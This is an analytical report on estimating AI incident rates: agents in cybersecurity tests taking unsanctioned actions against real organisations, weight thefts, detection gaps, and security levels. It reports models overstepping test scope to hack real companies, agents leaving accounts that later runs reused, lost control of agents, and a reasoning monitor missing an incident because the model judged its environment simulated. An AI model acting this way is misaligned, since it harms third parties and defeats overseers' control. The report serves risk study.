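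In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, with internet access deliberately switched on. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs (8.2%), which is about 1,900 times Anthropic's rate per run.

Part of the gap comes from how an incident was defined. AISI included failed attempts, such as malicious code that a human maintainer rejected, while Anthropic counted only cases in which a model got into somebody's systems. The test conditions probably explain more of the gap. Every AISI run had internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules.

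The next table gives the rates from both organisations. AISI states that only one of the ten runs involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and that all the other actions came from Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, so the figure for Mythos 5 is nine runs.

| Record | Events | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July review | 3 incidents | 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic, July review, counting runs | 6 runs | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
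| Anthropic, later and wider search | 4 incidents | about 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |
| AISI, all seven models | 10 runs | 122 runs | 1 in 12 |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 9 runs | 43 runs | 1 in 5 |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 run | 35 runs | 1 in 35 |

The runs behind the last two rows were not independent, which makes the apparent sevenfold difference between the models less reliable. AISI says the 19 unsanctioned actions it catalogued were not separate incidents. Most belonged to one sustained line of activity by Mythos 5. One agent also left accounts and instructions on a public website, and agents in later runs found and used them. One early run could therefore have contributed a good deal to the count of nine bad runs.

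The third row comes from a later assessment in which Anthropic extended its search to almost everything that might contain a similar case, including training environments and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It found four incidents in roughly 481 million transcripts. This rate is about 2,600 times lower than July's, even though three of the four incidents were also counted in July.

Both rates are correct for their own kind of exposure. The lower rate, four incidents in 481 million transcripts, covers everything Anthropic searched, and most of those transcripts offered little or no opportunity for an incident. The higher rate, 1 in 47,000, covers cybersecurity tests with a possible route to the internet. Multiplying a rate from one kind of exposure by the amount of another can give a badly wrong estimate. For example, applying the higher rate to all 481 million transcripts would predict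 about 10,000 incidents, when Anthropic found four.

The incident rate per run is the chance that a run gives the model an opportunity multiplied by the chance that the model takes it. Anthropic built a simulated version of a misconfigured test whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in roughly 80% of trials, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about how far these results apply to the real world, but the results suggest that the rate in the July review was low mainly because few runs offered such an opportunity. Repairing test environments reduces the first chance, and a new model can raise or lower the second, so a developer's past rate is a poor guide after either change.

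It is also unclear how to count the British case by developer. Anthropic trained the model that took most of the actions, but AISI ran the test on its own systems, and Anthropic does not include the case among its four incidents. Without a rule for such cases, an incident register could list this one twice or leave it out.

### When the record contains no events

The number of model weight thefts may be zero, depending on what we include. RAND's count of irreversible leaks included a Meta model in 2023 and, arguably, a Mistral model in 2024. Mantic's *Will AlphaFold 3 weights be leaked by 2025-01-31?*, a page on a site that mirrors prediction markets, notes that Meta's weights appeared on the web forum 4chan eight days after a restricted release. Since Meta had already begun to hand out the weights, this was probably not a theft from the company's own systems. The Linwei Ding and Fireworks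 AI cases don't count either, because Ding took other secrets and Fireworks does not train the leading models.

An anonymous comment on Mantic from around May 2026 said that none of four major developers had announced a theft of weights, and named two near misses. In April 2026, somebody gained unauthorised access to a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, but Anthropic said that nobody had stolen its weights. In 2023, an intruder got into an internal forum at OpenAI. An anonymous comment is weak evidence that something never happened, though none of the cases above contradicts it. A count of zero is defensible if it excludes leaks and covers only confirmed thefts of leading-edge weights.

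Suppose this record of zero thefts covers 30 developer-years, for example six developers over five years. Dividing zero by 30 gives a rate of zero, which would mean that theft is impossible. The upper limit that Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to laboratory viruses is more useful. It is 3 divided by the number of developer-years, which here gives 3/30, or 10% per developer per year.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit leaves 5% in one tail, while the interval for Anthropic's three incidents left 2.5% in each. Applying that stricter standard here would raise the limit to 12%.

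The same rule applies to the five models in AISI's test that did nothing unsanctioned. Together they made 44 runs, so the upper limit on their rate is about 7% per run. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 3%, so their clean record doesn't show that they behave better.

An upper limit is not an estimate. To get one from zero events, an analyst has to add something to the data, and Bayesian statistics provides a standard way of doing so. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which rates seemed plausible before the data came in. For Poisson counts, a convenient choice is the gamma distribution, whose density at a yearly rate of λ is proportional to

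λ^(a−1) × exp(−bλ),

where the analyst chooses a and b. The probability of seeing k incidents in an exposure of T is proportional to λ^k × exp(−Tλ). Multiplying the two gives

λ^(a+k−1) × exp(−(b+T)λ),

which is another gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + T in place of b. Its mean is

(a + k) / (b + T).

The prior therefore has the same effect on the mean as a earlier incidents in b earlier developer-years.

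Analysts who want the prior to have little influence often choose the Jeffreys prior, in which a is one half and b is zero. With no thefts in 30 developer-years, the posterior mean is 0.5/30, or about 1.7% a year. The distribution is lopsided, with a 50% probability that the rate is below 0.8% and a 5% probability that it is above 6.4%.

The half event that the Jeffreys prior adds matters a lot when the count is zero. A prior that treats all rates as equally plausible (a = 1, b = 0) doubles the mean to 3.3%. If we keep the Jeffreys prior but count the Meta leak, the mean is 1.5/30, or 5%, and counting Mistral as well raises it to 8.3%. Deciding which leaks resemble thefts therefore affects the estimate more than choosing between these two priors.

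### Incidents that nobody recorded

The detection probability is the chance that an incident which occurred is found and enters the record. If it is the same for every incident, then

observed rate = true rate × detection probability.

This is thinning again, with detection as the criterion instead of serious harm. The true rate is the observed rate divided by the detection probability, so if half of all incidents are detected, the true rate is twice the observed one.

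Anthropic's record shows how much undetected incidents can distort an estimate. The company began its review on 23 July 2026 and had identified all three incidents by the next day. On 22 July, its record for the same 141,006 runs contained none, so the rule of three would have given an upper limit of 3/141,006, or about 1 in 47,000. Two days later, an analyst would have reached the same figure as the central estimate. The formula was correct, but the record was clean only because nobody had looked for incidents.

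Anthropic managed to contact two of the three affected organisations before it published its review, and neither had detected the activity. A register based on complaints from victims would have shown nothing. By contrast, OpenAI has said that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told it about the July attack by OpenAI's agents. At AISI, a general security monitor detected unusual data leaving a test system three days after the unsanctioned behaviour had begun.

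Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. To save time, the company had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

The July search thus found three of at least four incidents, a detection probability of 75% at most. The overlooked runs were missing from the rate's denominator too, so dividing the rate by 0.75, which gives about 1 in 35,000, may be the wrong correction. Anthropic doesn't say how many runs were overlooked, but if there were 47,000, the corrected rate would still be 1 in 47,000. Leaving out whole batches of runs can make the rate too high or too low, whereas missing an incident among the examined runs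 makes it too low.

The later search of 481 million transcripts began with a scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity, which is somewhat reassuring. But a search that catches each incident with probability d catches all four with probability d⁴, which is 5% when d is about 47%. The result is therefore compatible with a search that misses half of all incidents. Its designers also already knew what the four incidents looked like, so those incidents may have been easier to find than unfamiliar kinds.

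Irregular says such cases are hard to spot because attacking is the assigned task in a cybersecurity test, so the logs are full of attacks and ordinary monitoring tools flag most of them. The incidents also usually came late in a simulation, often after hundreds of steps.

The detection probability may also be lowest for the incidents that matter most. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. They would have missed the incident that worried the company most, which involved Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated, but they caught the other incidents in the comparison. If serious incidents are harder to detect, dividing the total count by an average detection probability would add too many mild incidents and too few serious ones. Anthropic found that its other monitors, which block actions as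 they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

When a record contains no events, imperfect detection reduces the effective exposure. If only half of all weight thefts would become known, 30 developer-years provide as much evidence as 15 years of perfect detection. The upper limit rises from 10% to 20% a year, and the Jeffreys mean from 1.7% to 3.3%. If one theft in ten would become known, the upper limit is one theft per developer per year, and the mean is 17%. A low probability of detection is plausible because a thief copies the weights and leaves the originals in place, and both the thief and the victim may prefer to keep quiet. Nobody can estimate that probability from a record that contains no thefts.

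### Reporting rules and the California complaint

Mandatory reporting could make incidents more likely to appear in the public record, but current rules leave large gaps. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. It covers unauthorised access to weights, and loss of control of a model, only where someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Most of the incidents described above would probably fall outside those provisions, and so would a silent theft of weights. A report must include the date and a short description of the incident but not the number of test runs, so these reports can supply part of the numerator of an incident rate but not the denominator.

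Voluntary disclosure covers more, but the developer decides what to disclose. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to lean towards transparency even when their significance was uncertain, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*.

Two months later, California sued OpenAI. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents "over 80 times during testing", a much larger number than the company had made public. In his public statement, Attorney General Rob Bonta referred more loosely to "80 known incidents".

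No court has ruled on this allegation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the figure covers cases the company itself reported, and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks. In KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem every major AI developer has identified, but he did not dispute the number in that statement.

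We cannot calculate a rate from eighty losses of control without knowing how many runs they came from. The rate would be 1 in 10,000 if there were 800,000 runs, and 1 in a million if there were 80 million (both totals are invented). The complaint's introduction also does not define a loss of control. Some cases may have stayed inside OpenAI's network, since the complaint describes one attack in which agents compromised the company's internal systems. The state also says OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

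The figure of 80 cases does allow a rough check of how complete the public record is. YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026), a report by a small outlet, says that the complaint contrasts the 80 cases with 27 that OpenAI had reported publicly. If both numbers count the same kind of event, at most about a third of OpenAI's known cases had become public. Multiplying every developer's public count by three would assume that the others disclose the same share of their incidents as OpenAI, and it would leave out incidents that the developers have not discovered.

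Counting agents would give yet another result. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to the same report. Anthropic's four runs present the same problem on a smaller scale. When estimating a rate, it is best to treat the attack as one event.

### Expert judgement and forecasts

When records are this thin, analysts also ask experts for estimates. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk as the product of three terms: how often a chain of events begins, the probability that it runs to completion, and the harm if it does. They rely on experts to estimate these terms because historical data is scarce, and they note that the nuclear industry commonly does the same. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range. The experts then discuss their differences and estimate again. A computer draws many random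 values from the resulting distributions to find the spread of possible outcomes.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried this on AI-assisted cyberattacks in a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Nine cybersecurity experts made two rounds of estimates for one type of attack. The experts differed widely in how confident they were, and they disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or of attempts per year, than about the probability that a given step would succeed. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't exceed 1, while a number of attempts has no such limit. An incident rate is a frequency, so it depends on the kind of quantity on which the experts agreed least. Murray and colleagues advise against using the study's exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

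Expert estimates can serve as the prior in the gamma calculation and then be updated with the incident record. Suppose one expert expects a 10% yearly rate of weight theft and another expects 2%, each with as much confidence as if the estimate were based on a single past theft. The first prior has a = 1 and b = 10, and the second has a = 1 and b = 50. After 30 developer-years without a theft, the first expert's mean falls to 1/40, or 2.5%, and the second's to 1/80, or 1.25%. The gap between them shrinks from a factor of five to a factor of two, but it shrinks this much because both invented priors are weak. If an expert were as confident in the 10% rate as if it were based on ten thefts in 100 developer-years, the same record would lower the mean only to 7.7%.

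*Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), a question on Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, asked whether the weights of Meta's OPT-175B would leak or be hacked by the start of 2023. The median of 57 forecasts was 1%, and it did not happen. This one outcome is very little evidence that the forecasters were accurate, since it was likely even if the true chance of a leak or hack was 10%. The mean forecast was 3.4%, so using the mean instead of the median more than triples the implied rate. The weights of a different Meta model did leak in 2023.

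Forecasts about whether an event will be confirmed require more care to interpret. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…* concerns whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face also copied any of OpenAI's weights. On 9 September 2026, the forecast was 7%, from 14 forecasters. For the answer to be yes, the agents must have taken weights and somebody must confirm it before the end of the year. If forecasters thought a real theft had a 50% chance of being confirmed in time, their 7% would imply a 14% chance that the theft happened. The question covers a single event, so the forecast doesn't give a yearly rate.

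A third question comes closer to an aggregate probability. Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier* asks whether weights from any leading AI developer will be stolen or leaked before 2030. On 28 December 2024, the crowd median stood at 65%, with only six forecasters. If we assume ten independent developers with equal rates over five years, we can run the basic formula backwards, as Klotz and Sylvester did for the Kansas laboratory:

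p = 1 − (1 − 0.65)^(1/50) = 2.1% a year.

Changing the forecast from 65% to 50% would lower each developer's estimated rate to 1.4% a year, and changing it to 80% would raise the rate to 3.2%. The number of developers matters as much. With five developers the rate would be 4.1%, and with twenty it would be 1.0%. The assumption that incidents at different developers are independent matters most. If every theft or leak struck all ten developers at once, each developer's yearly probability would have to be 19% to produce the same 65%.

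The 2.1% is close to the Jeffreys mean of 1.7%, but the agreement is partly accidental. The Metaculus question includes leaks, which were not counted in the 30 developer-years. With the Meta leak included, the Jeffreys mean was 5%. The six forecasters also knew about that leak when they made their forecast, so combining their forecast with the record as if the two were independent would count the leak twice.

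## Unequal developers, uncertain rates and attackers who choose their targets

The calculations so far have given every developer the same incident rate, p, although some developers surely guard their systems better than others and nobody knows any of the rates exactly. Both problems can be described as variation in p. For a given average p, known differences between developers raise the aggregate probability, while uncertainty about a rate that all developers share lowers it.

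### Known differences between developers

Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the yearly probabilities of N independent developers, with an average of p. The chance that none of them has an incident is the product of all the values of 1 − pᵢ. Numbers with a fixed average have their largest product when they are all equal, so

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_N) ≤ (1 − p)^N.

For a given average probability of an incident, a year without incidents is most likely when all developers are equally secure. If two developers have incident probabilities of p + d and p − d, the chance of such a year is (1 − p)² − d², so any gap between them makes an incident more likely.

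If the average risk stays the same, differences between developers have a small effect on the chance of at least one incident. When ten developers each have a 5% chance of an incident in a year, the chance of at least one is 40.1%. If two are at 20% and eight at 1.25%, the average is still 5% and the chance is 42.1%. If one is at 50% and the other nine are at zero, the chance is 50%. It can't be higher than that, because the chance of at least one incident can't exceed the sum of the individual probabilities, which is 50% in all three cases.

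If we describe the developers by rates instead of probabilities, the effect of inequality disappears. The Poisson chance of no incident depends only on the sum of the rates, so ten developers with an average rate of 0.05 have a 39.3% chance of at least one incident, however unequal they are. As long as incidents occur at random, an analyst with a good estimate of the average rate can calculate this chance without knowing which developers are careless.

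### A rate that nobody knows

Now suppose that all ten developers are equally secure, but that their common p is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The average is again 5%. The chance of at least one incident is 9.6% if p is 1% and 61.1% if p is 9%, which average to 35.3%. This is lower than the 40.1% chance when p is known to be 5%, because the chance of an incident rises more slowly as p increases. Raising p from 5% to 9% adds 21 percentage points, but lowering it to 1% removes almost 31.

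The developers in this example have no connection with one another, but their incidents are not independent from the analyst's point of view. If one developer has an incident, the probability that the common p is 9% rises from 50% to 90%, and the probability of an incident at each of the others rises from 5% to 8.2%.

The next table compares several ways p can vary around the same average. All the inputs are illustrative, and each developer's p stays the same from year to year.

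| Ten developers, average p of 5% | At least one incident in one year | In five years |
|---|---|---|
| All at 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% |
| Two at 20%, eight at 1.25% | 42.1% | 93.5% |
| Five at 1%, five at 9% | 40.7% | 92.6% |
| Each at 1% or 9%, by its own coin toss | 40.1% | 90.8% |
| All at 1% or all at 9%, by one coin toss | 35.3% | 69.3% |

Only the single coin toss makes much difference, and its effect grows with the number of years. Uncertainty about AI developers is probably a mixture of the last two rows. They face many of the same attackers and use similar equipment, so an analyst who is too optimistic about one is likely to be too optimistic about all. But they also have their own staff and habits, and errors about those partly cancel out. (A fault that strikes several developers at once is a separate source of dependence.)

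### The next fifty developer-years

The same effect appears when an analyst estimates a rate from a short record. The earlier weight-theft example had no thefts in 30 developer-years. The 30 developer-years were illustrative, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. With the Jeffreys prior, the example gave a gamma distribution for the yearly rate with a = 0.5, b = 30 and a mean of 1.7%.

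Suppose we want the chance of at least one theft in the next 50 developer-years, for example among ten developers over five years. The quick method is to plug the mean rate into the Poisson formula. The expected number of thefts is 50 × 0.5/30, or 0.83, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.83), or about 57%.

The plug-in method treats the mean as if it were the true rate. The full predictive calculation instead works out the chance of no theft at every possible rate and averages the results, giving each rate its weight in the gamma distribution. For a future exposure of T, the average has a simple form:

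P(no theft) = (b / (b + T))^a.

In the predictive calculation, the chance of no theft is (30/80)^0.5, or 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of at least one. The expected number of thefts is 0.83 in both calculations. In the predictive one, much of that comes from a small chance that the rate is high and several thefts occur. There is also an even chance that the rate is below 0.8% a year, and at 0.8% the chance of at least one theft in 50 developer-years would be only about a third.

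The gap between the two methods narrows as evidence accumulates. If we apply the same prior to Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 test runs, the chance of at least one incident in the next 100,000 runs is 92% by the plug-in method and 85% by the predictive one.

The predictive calculation still depends on the analyst's other choices. With the prior that treats all rates as equally plausible, the 39% becomes 63%. If we keep the Jeffreys prior but count the leak of Meta's model as a theft, the result is 77%. The calculation also assumes the same rate for all developers and all years, past and future.

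### Security levels, ratings and commitments

Discussions of how well developers protect their weights often use a scale from RAND. It sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker that a system can probably stop. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop, lists the resources behind one operation in each class.

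| Level | Attackers a system at this level should stop | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000, several days |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Up to $10,000, several weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million, several months |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Up to $10 million, a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion, several years |

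To turn a developer's security level into a yearly incident rate, an analyst has to multiply the number of operations each class of attacker runs a year by the chance that one succeeds, then add the results. Suppose a developer at SL3 faces ten criminal operations a year, each with a 0.5% chance of success, and one state operation with a 30% chance. The expected number of thefts is 0.35 a year, and the state operation accounts for 0.30 of it. Halving the criminals' chance of success would only lower the total to 0.325.

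RAND scores the feasibility of each kind of attack for each class of attacker from 1 to 5, but these scores can't be used as probabilities of success. They are rough averages of expert opinion about a single operation, usually against an average technology company with only basic security. The experts agreed on what the lowest two security levels require but disagreed deeply about the highest two. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. One expert might therefore put a state attacker's chance of success against a given developer close to zero, and another close to one.

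Published estimates of companies' security levels are informed judgements. In December 2024, Dean placed OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 for protecting weights, assuming that around 1,000 employees could work with them, and thought that Google might be at level 3. In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* judged the leading companies to be broadly at SL3. It noted that Anthropic had reported one control from the SL4 list and progress towards another, but had suffered several lapses that spring. This assessment roughly matches the Financial Times report about OpenAI and Anthropic. None of these sources reports a measured probability that an attack would succeed.

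Stated commitments are easier to find. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and lists model weight security among their common elements. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the top security level, in May 2026. But RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024, and a written standard doesn't show that anyone meets it.

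The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine companies from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Seven experts graded safety practices in general, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. None of the 37 indicators directly tests how hard the weights are to steal, so there is no sound way to turn these grades into values of p. The index also warns that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from their companies' conduct, so stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice.

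Developers differ in how many people have access to their most sensitive research, which an auditor could count. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of the people with such access at a leading American company secretly pass information to a rival state, roughly the share of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. If each person's chance of being a spy is independent, a company with 1,000 such people has a 99% chance of employing at least one spy, while a company with 100 has a 39% chance. RAND's experts disagreed about whether to reduce the number of people with access to weights to the low tens. Giving fewer people access clearly reduces this risk, but we can't tell from the headcount how often a spy would manage to copy the weights.

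### Thieves who choose the easiest target

Even a reliable list of developers' security levels would not determine the aggregate probability, because thieves could use the same list to choose their targets. *Interdependent Defense Games* (2012) replaced the chance events of earlier security models with an attacker who chooses whom to attack.

Suppose ten developers hold equally useful models and one thief makes one attempt a year. An attempt has a 20% chance of success at two of the developers and a 1.25% chance at the other eight. A thief who picked a developer at random would succeed 5% of the time, but one who knew which two were weak would succeed 20% of the time. If the eight stronger developers cut the chance of a successful theft to 0.1%, the random thief's chance would fall to 4.1%, but the informed thief's would stay at 20%. If the two weak developers instead cut theirs to 5%, the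 informed thief's chance would fall to 5%.

Average security is misleading here because a thief needs only one copy of the weights and can steal it from the developer with the weakest security. Similarly, RAND points out that if a single developer has a less secure copy of its weights, a thief can steal that copy, however good the rest of its security is. On misuse rather than theft, FAR.AI found in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the strength of four developers' safeguards varied more than a hundredfold, and it expects attackers who fail with one model to try others.

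A developer that improves its security may also divert attacks to other developers. Suppose a thief makes one attempt a year to steal model weights, tossing a coin to choose between developers A and B, and succeeds 20% of the time against either. Each developer then has a 10% yearly chance of a theft. If A reduces the success rate of attempts against it to 1%, the thief will always choose B. A's yearly chance of a theft falls to zero and B's rises to 20%. Judged by A's own record, the investment would look like a complete success, even though the chance of a theft somewhere is still 20%.

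*Multidefender Security Games* (2015) studies this effect alongside an opposite one. When defenders' systems are connected, better security at one also protects the others, because an attack is less likely to spread from it. Whether A's investment helps or harms B therefore depends on how closely their systems are linked.

Models are rarely equally useful, and *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) considers an attacker who weighs the chance of success against the value of the target. Suppose the best model is worth 10 to a thief and an attempt to steal it has a 5% chance of success, while a lesser model is worth 1 and an attempt has a 20% chance. The expected values are 0.5 and 0.2, so the thief targets the best model. If its developer reduces the 5% to 1%, the expected value falls to 0.1 and the thief switches to the lesser model. The chance of a theft rises from 5% to 20%, but the expected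 value of what the thief takes falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Someone who looked only at the aggregate probability would wrongly conclude that this worthwhile improvement had made things worse.

Bono argues that developers in this position will spend too much on private defences, which partly push attacks onto others, and too little on sharing warnings, which would help everyone. He derives his main results for a single defender and says he has not formally derived this claim for several.

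Attackers choose how hard to try as well as whom to attack. In a simplified version of Bono's formula, the chance of a breach is

q = q₀h / (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δd)),

where q₀ is the chance before either side invests in AI, h is the boost that AI gives the attacker, d is the defender's investment and δ is the effectiveness of each unit of it. As the attacker invests more, h rises and δ falls. With an invented q₀ of 5%, a defence with δd equal to 1 reduces the chance to 2.6%. If the attacker responds by doubling h and halving δ, the chance rises to 6.6%. The defence is still worthwhile, since without it the chance would be 9.5%, but an estimate made before the attacker responded would be much too low.

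Target choice can also make incidents negatively dependent, meaning that an incident at one developer makes incidents at the others less likely. Suppose a single thief picks one of ten developers at random each year and succeeds half the time. Each developer has a 5% chance of a theft, as in the opening example, but two thefts cannot happen in the same year. The individual probabilities therefore add up to a 50% chance of at least one theft, compared with 40.1% under the formula for independent developers.

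How much this matters depends on who the attackers are. An attacker with enough resources can go after several developers at once rather than choosing one. American security agencies said in September 2026 that six Chinese firms had run large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation is not theft of weights, but the campaigns show that attackers who target one developer's model may target others too. Several states may also each want their own copy of a model, so one state's success wouldn't stop the others from trying. Displacement hardly applies to insiders, who can usually steal only from their own employer, or to AI systems that leave a test environment.

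### A 95% chance of resisting one attempt

RAND defines most of its levels by what a system "can likely thwart", without saying how likely. Dean specifies that a developer reaches a given level for model weights if it has a 95% chance of withstanding an attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal them in under two months.

The standard's 95% chance of resisting an attack applies to a single attempt. If a developer faces six independent attempts a year, its chance of losing its weights is 1 − 0.95^6, or 26.5%. If ten developers all meet the standard and each faces six such attempts, the chance that at least one of them loses its weights is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. Reducing that to 5% would require each developer to have a 99.91% chance of resisting each attempt.

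Six attempts a year is an assumption. RAND says leading state institutions can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but it doesn't say how many of these target AI developers. With one attempt per developer per year, the 95% falls to 40%. The two-month limit also leaves out slower attacks. OC4 operations can last a year, so a developer could meet the level 4 standard and still be vulnerable to a theft that takes eight months.

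The assumption of independence is harder to justify, particularly when the same attacker returns to the same defence. Suppose one defence in twenty has a hole that this attacker always finds, and the rest have none. The first attempt has a 5% chance of success. If it fails, the defence has no such hole, and the next five attempts will fail too. The chance of a theft over the year is therefore still 5%, whereas six independent attempts would give 26.5%. If ten developers each have a one-in-twenty chance of such a hole, independently of one another, the chance of at least one theft is 40%, compared with 95% if all sixty attempts were independent.

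A less extreme case gives results between these figures. Suppose one defence in ten has a hole, and each attempt against such a defence has a 50% chance of finding it. The first attempt on a developer again has a 5% chance of success, but six attempts have a 9.8% chance of at least one success, and six attempts on each of ten developers have a 65% chance. Shared uncertainty has the same effect here as it did earlier, except that the unknown rate is now shared by several attempts on one developer.

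Learning by the attacker, which Clymer and colleagues feared from AI systems, by contrast raises the chance of an incident. If the chance of success rose by five percentage points with each attempt, from 5% on the first to 30% on the sixth, the chance of at least one success over the year would be 69%. A developer that notices an attempt can also learn from it and fix the weakness. But RAND reports that most advanced groups, such as state attackers, remain undiscovered for years, so the developer may not know of any attempts to learn from.

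An intruder who stays inside a system for a year is making one long attempt rather than several short ones, so it makes more sense to count each attacker's whole campaign against a developer as one trial, with its own chance of success. Campaigns by unrelated attackers using different methods are closer to independent than repeated attempts by one attacker, although they might still find the same vulnerability.

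## Causes that strike several developers at once

Unrelated attackers can cause connected incidents by finding the same vulnerability. Developers also hire the same suppliers, and a supplier's mistake can affect all of its customers. In 2026, test environments run by an outside firm, Irregular, led to incidents with models from four leading developers. Irregular and its critics disagree about whether these were one incident or several.

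### Four developers and one testing firm

Irregular, an Israeli company, builds simulated networks in which AI models attempt cyberattacks. Developers use the results to judge how dangerous a model is before they release it. Some of these simulations were mistakenly connected to the internet, so models from developers such as Anthropic broke into the systems of real organisations.

Anthropic alerted Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular alerted OpenAI two days later. Anthropic was the first to disclose its cases, on 30 July. OpenAI (2026) published its own case on 4 August, and Meta confirmed another the next day. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said the case resembled those at other companies, in a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, adds that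 the model changed the internal systems of the company it hacked.

Google was the last to disclose its incident, on 18 September. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Gemini broke into the companies in May and that Google saw no need to tell the public because they suffered no harm. Google learned of the break-ins from Irregular in late July, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*.

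| Developer | First made public | Incidents disclosed | Did the target's invented name match a real one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July (a fourth incident later) | 4 | In at least one |
| OpenAI | 4 August | 1 | Yes |
| Meta | 5 August | 1 | Not stated |
| Google | 18 September | 3 | In one or all three, depending on the account |

All nine incidents required the open connection, including Anthropic's fourth, which SecurityWeek reports also happened in an environment built by Irregular. The reason a model turned to a real organisation varied. The invented company name that matched a real domain explains one of Anthropic's incidents, OpenAI's incident and at least one of Google's. Two of Anthropic's other incidents arose in different scenarios with no matching name, so they have only Irregular and the open connection in common with the rest.

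The causes of Google's and Meta's incidents are less clear. Engadget reports that one of Google's three incidents involved a matching name and that Gemini came across the other two companies while searching online, but TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* reports a matching name in all three. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, describes Meta's statement as brief and vague. According to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026), Irregular told the BBC that Meta's case was the "exact same" issue Anthropic had disclosed. However, Anthropic had disclosed three incidents with different scenarios.

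It is also unclear whether the open connection was one fault or several. Anthropic attributes it to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the same explanation. One wrong setting may have covered every customer's tests, or Irregular may have misunderstood each customer separately, perhaps because of the same careless procedure. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure and said the firm had fixed the problem within a day, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. A repair that quick suggests a single fault, but Lahav has published few technical details.

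### One incident or nine

In its 14 August account of the incidents, Irregular wrote that the disclosures all referred to one underlying issue from a single test scenario and were "not materially separate incidents". A week earlier, it had declined to say whether the fault had affected any other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, rejected this way of counting. “A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident,” he said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He accused Irregular of contradicting itself, because its post also links internet access to many different incidents at multiple organisations.

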